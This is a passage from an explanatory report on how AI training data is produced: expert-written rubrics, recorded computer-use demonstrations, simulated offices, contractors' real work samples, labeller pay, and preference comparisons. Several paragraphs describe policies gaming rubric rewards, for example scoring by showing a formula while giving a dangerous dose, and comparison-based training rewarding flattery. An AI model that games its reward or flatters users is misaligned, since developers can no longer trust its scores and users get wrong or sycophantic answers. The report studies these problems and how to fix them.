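Suppose one answer applies the dosing formula, uses the patient's results correctly and notes that the case needs caution, but recommends all 780 units without mentioning the risks. Under the scoring formula above, it earns 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9 points out of 22. Another answer recommends 150 units and explains why, without showing a calculation or using the patient's data. It earns 5 + 4 = 9. The two tie, although the first dose is five times too large. With the weights that the researchers used for training,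 the safe answer scores higher, at 0.49 against 0.38, but a policy could still raise its average score by producing the formula and the patient's data while getting the dose wrong.

In ResearchRubrics, longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's systems also tended to score higher, with correlations between length and score of about 0.24 to 0.28. Longer reports may contain more useful information, or the grader may be more lenient with them. Sharma and colleagues point out that separating these explanations would require an experiment that varied length while keeping the information the same.

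Evidence from 2026 suggests that rubrics need to penalize padding. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes two medical tests of language models by micro1, another company that supplies training data, with criteria written by experts. In both, penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models. This is consistent with strong models already meeting most of the positive criteria and differing mainly in what else they include. Both tests evaluate finished models, so they do not establish that training on rubrics caused the additions.

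Researchers have answered the objection in several ways, most directly by combining rubrics with answers that a program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, cites a study in which this combination beat either kind of reward alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. But a program can't check the wording of a condolence letter as it can a bicarbonate dose, so this approach helps least with the tasks for which developers most need rubrics.

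Another partial remedy is to have the grader read the whole rubric and give one score, so that it can mark down an answer for a dangerous dose whatever else the answer gets right. This brings back some of the unguided judgment that rubrics were meant to replace. Rubrics are also easier to repair than a reward model. A developer who finds a policy exploiting a criterion can read the criterion, see what is missing and pay for a new version. Dzieza describes a roughly similar practice, in which customers buy a batch of data, pause the project to see how it affects the model, and come back with different requirements.

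### Recording work on a computer

Models that operate software usually start from demonstrations, because scoring a finished spreadsheet does not show a model which menus to open. WebGPT's demonstrations in 2021 were recorded in a browser, but recordings now cover the whole computer. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published a recording tool and AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 tasks recorded on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu computers.

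Labellers installed the tool on their own machines and received a list of about 200 applications and websites. One task was to insert a table with five rows and two columns in a particular slide. The tool ran in the background and saved a video of the screen, every mouse and keyboard signal, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and text on screen. Labellers could review and edit the recording before submitting it with a written instruction. The researchers asked for tasks of more than 15 steps, rejected any with fewer than five, and had people check each task for a clear goal, variety and complexity.

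A single task can produce thousands of signals, so software condenses them. It merges individual key presses into one piece of typed text and a series of scrolls into one scroll, and keeps only the start and end points of the mouse's path. This leaves an average of 18.6 actions per task, or about 420,000 in total.

The software then pairs each action with the screen as it looked beforehand. For a click, it uses the screen from before the mouse began to move. An image from just before the click would show the pointer already on the right button, and a model could learn to click wherever the pointer was. That shortcut would be useless after training, when the model has to find the button itself.

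These pairs alone made poor training data. A model fine-tuned on about 27,000 trajectories, some of them from the Chinese company Moonshot AI's unpublished recordings, completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. A recording shows what the person did but not why, so the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the screens before and after each action and write reasoning that could have led to it. With this reasoning, other kinds of training data and a much larger model, they reached 45.0% on a corrected version of OSWorld, a record for open models at the time. Several things changed between the two results, but in separate tests the researchers also found the written reasoning important.

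Unlike in earlier collections, labellers did not have to perform tasks perfectly. Claude identified mistaken and redundant steps, and training skipped them. The explanations of what had gone wrong stayed in the history for the next step, so the model could learn to notice mistakes and recover from them, which flawless demonstrations do not show.

Demonstrations of computer use now often serve as a starting point for reinforcement learning. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open platform with more than 30,000 tasks whose outcomes a program can verify. The same software prepares stored demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and runs the model's own attempts for reinforcement learning. Both training methods improved open models.

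### Simulated offices and real files

Recorded clicks show how to use software, but much office work consists of finding what matters in many documents and messages. Companies get such documents and messages by inventing a workplace or by buying some from a real one.

Mercor calls the invented kind "world-building". Dzieza describes teams of lawyers, consultants, bankers or teachers who receive email accounts, calendars and chat apps and role-play a team in their own profession. They create a hundred or more documents around a project, such as a fictional mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business. One labeller's team did this in several 16-hour days. A second team then looks for tasks that a model fails at in this simulated office, and writes rubrics and golden outputs for them. There appear to be many such workplaces, judging by references to names like "Management Consulting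 World No. 133".

Palazzolo reports in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* that AI developers are also teaching models to use workplace programs, including Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for customer support and Cerner for health records.

Invented documents do not reveal anyone's confidential information, and a set covering a whole team's work can support many tasks. But they may be tidier than real ones, because people who write a hundred documents in a few days are unlikely to reproduce years of abandoned drafts and half-remembered decisions.

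In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, the data business of a job-search platform, were asking contractors to upload work from current or past jobs. Hills's *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples* describes each submission as the original request from a manager or client, paired with what the contractor produced in response. Storyboard18 lists Word documents, presentations, spreadsheets and code among the files, and reports that OpenAI wanted the files themselves rather than summaries.

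The pair has the same structure as a prompt and a demonstration, so a developer could fine-tune a model on it. The developer could also write a rubric using the finished file as the reference answer. Hills says OpenAI aimed to test AI agents against professionals' work, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* also mentions training.

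Confidentiality is the obvious problem, because people seldom own the reports they write for an employer. OpenAI told contractors to remove proprietary and personal information and gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for this. Legal experts quoted in the coverage warned that this leaves contractors to decide what counts as confidential. A contractor can delete a client's name and still leave a pricing method that a competitor would recognise. Thorough scrubbing also removes useful context, because the details that identify a company often explain why the work took the form it did.

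Mercor sets a different limit, promising in its job listing *Expert Reviewer (PhD Degree or Professors Preferred)* that the work will not involve confidential information from any employer. Wang and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem with recordings from personal computers, and they had labellers sign consent forms and added several layers of privacy protection. People may still avoid their real correspondence and accounts when they know a tool is recording, which would leave the dullest and most private parts of computer work out of the data.

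### Pay, deadlines and labellers who use AI

Expert time is the main expense. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from November 2025, gives Mercor's advertised contract rates as $20 to $185 an hour. Its competitor Surge AI offered up to $1,000 an hour to start-up chief executives and venture capitalists. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more.

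Actual earnings look much lower. Mercor was paying out more than $1.5 million a day when Bloomberg reported on it, and about 30,000 people worked through it each week, according to Dzieza's March 2026 article. If both figures held at the same time, the average person earned about $350 a week. Projects stop and start without warning, and Mercor's *Rubrics Writer / Auditor* page now directs designers to a listing that stays open whether or not there is any work.

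Labellers also told Dzieza that demands tended to rise during a project while pay and time fell. Katya's third project was nearly the same as her first, but it also required her to stump the model, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. On some projects, software tracked labellers' activity to the second. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris switched it off to read the instructions, and worked unpaid when a task ran over. Estimates of what a rubric costs, or how long a careful one takes, will therefore be too low if they are based on recorded hours.

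Data companies forbid labellers to use AI but constantly struggle to enforce the rule. One retail expert had to invent inventory-dashboard requests that a model could not fulfil. As the target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then three and a half, the expert asked Copilot and ChatGPT for ideas, then used another chatbot to make the result sound more human.

How much this harms the data depends on which parts of the work the labeller leaves to the model. Gunjal and colleagues got good rewards from model-written rubrics as long as the model had a reference answer. An expert who knows the answer and uses a model to tidy the criteria may therefore do little damage. If the model also supplies the answer, the customer pays for expertise but gets something closer to the weaker rubrics written without a reference. Difficult requests written by a chatbot may also reflect weaknesses that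 developers already know about.

### Comparisons in late 2026

Companies publish little about how much comparison work they still buy. Contrary Research, which writes profiles of private companies, attributes Mercor's move into training data in 2024 and 2025 partly to AI labs' demand for experts to do RLHF. Labellers still judged finished answers in 2026. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in *I Work in Hollywood*, recalls reading a user's conversation with a chatbot, deciding whether it met the standards in a guidebook, rating the reply from 1 to 5 and writing a justification. Katya's second project involved judging a chatbot's conversations with people who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam, partly on whether its tone was appropriate. Both tasks produce ratings or checks against criteria rather than choices between two answers.

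Side-by-side choices are still collected, most visibly from users of ChatGPT and public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena. Companies can also use them to test a new version before release, but this risks rewarding flattery, a problem OpenAI had in 2025.

Researchers now also use comparisons to check automatic graders. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, each with an answer that a practitioner had approved, and edited every answer to make a slightly worse version. They then counted how often graders of different sizes gave the approved answer the higher score. Every grader did better with a rubric than without one, and the smallest improved most. Here, people's preferences are used to test the model that assigns the rewards rather than to train the policy directly.
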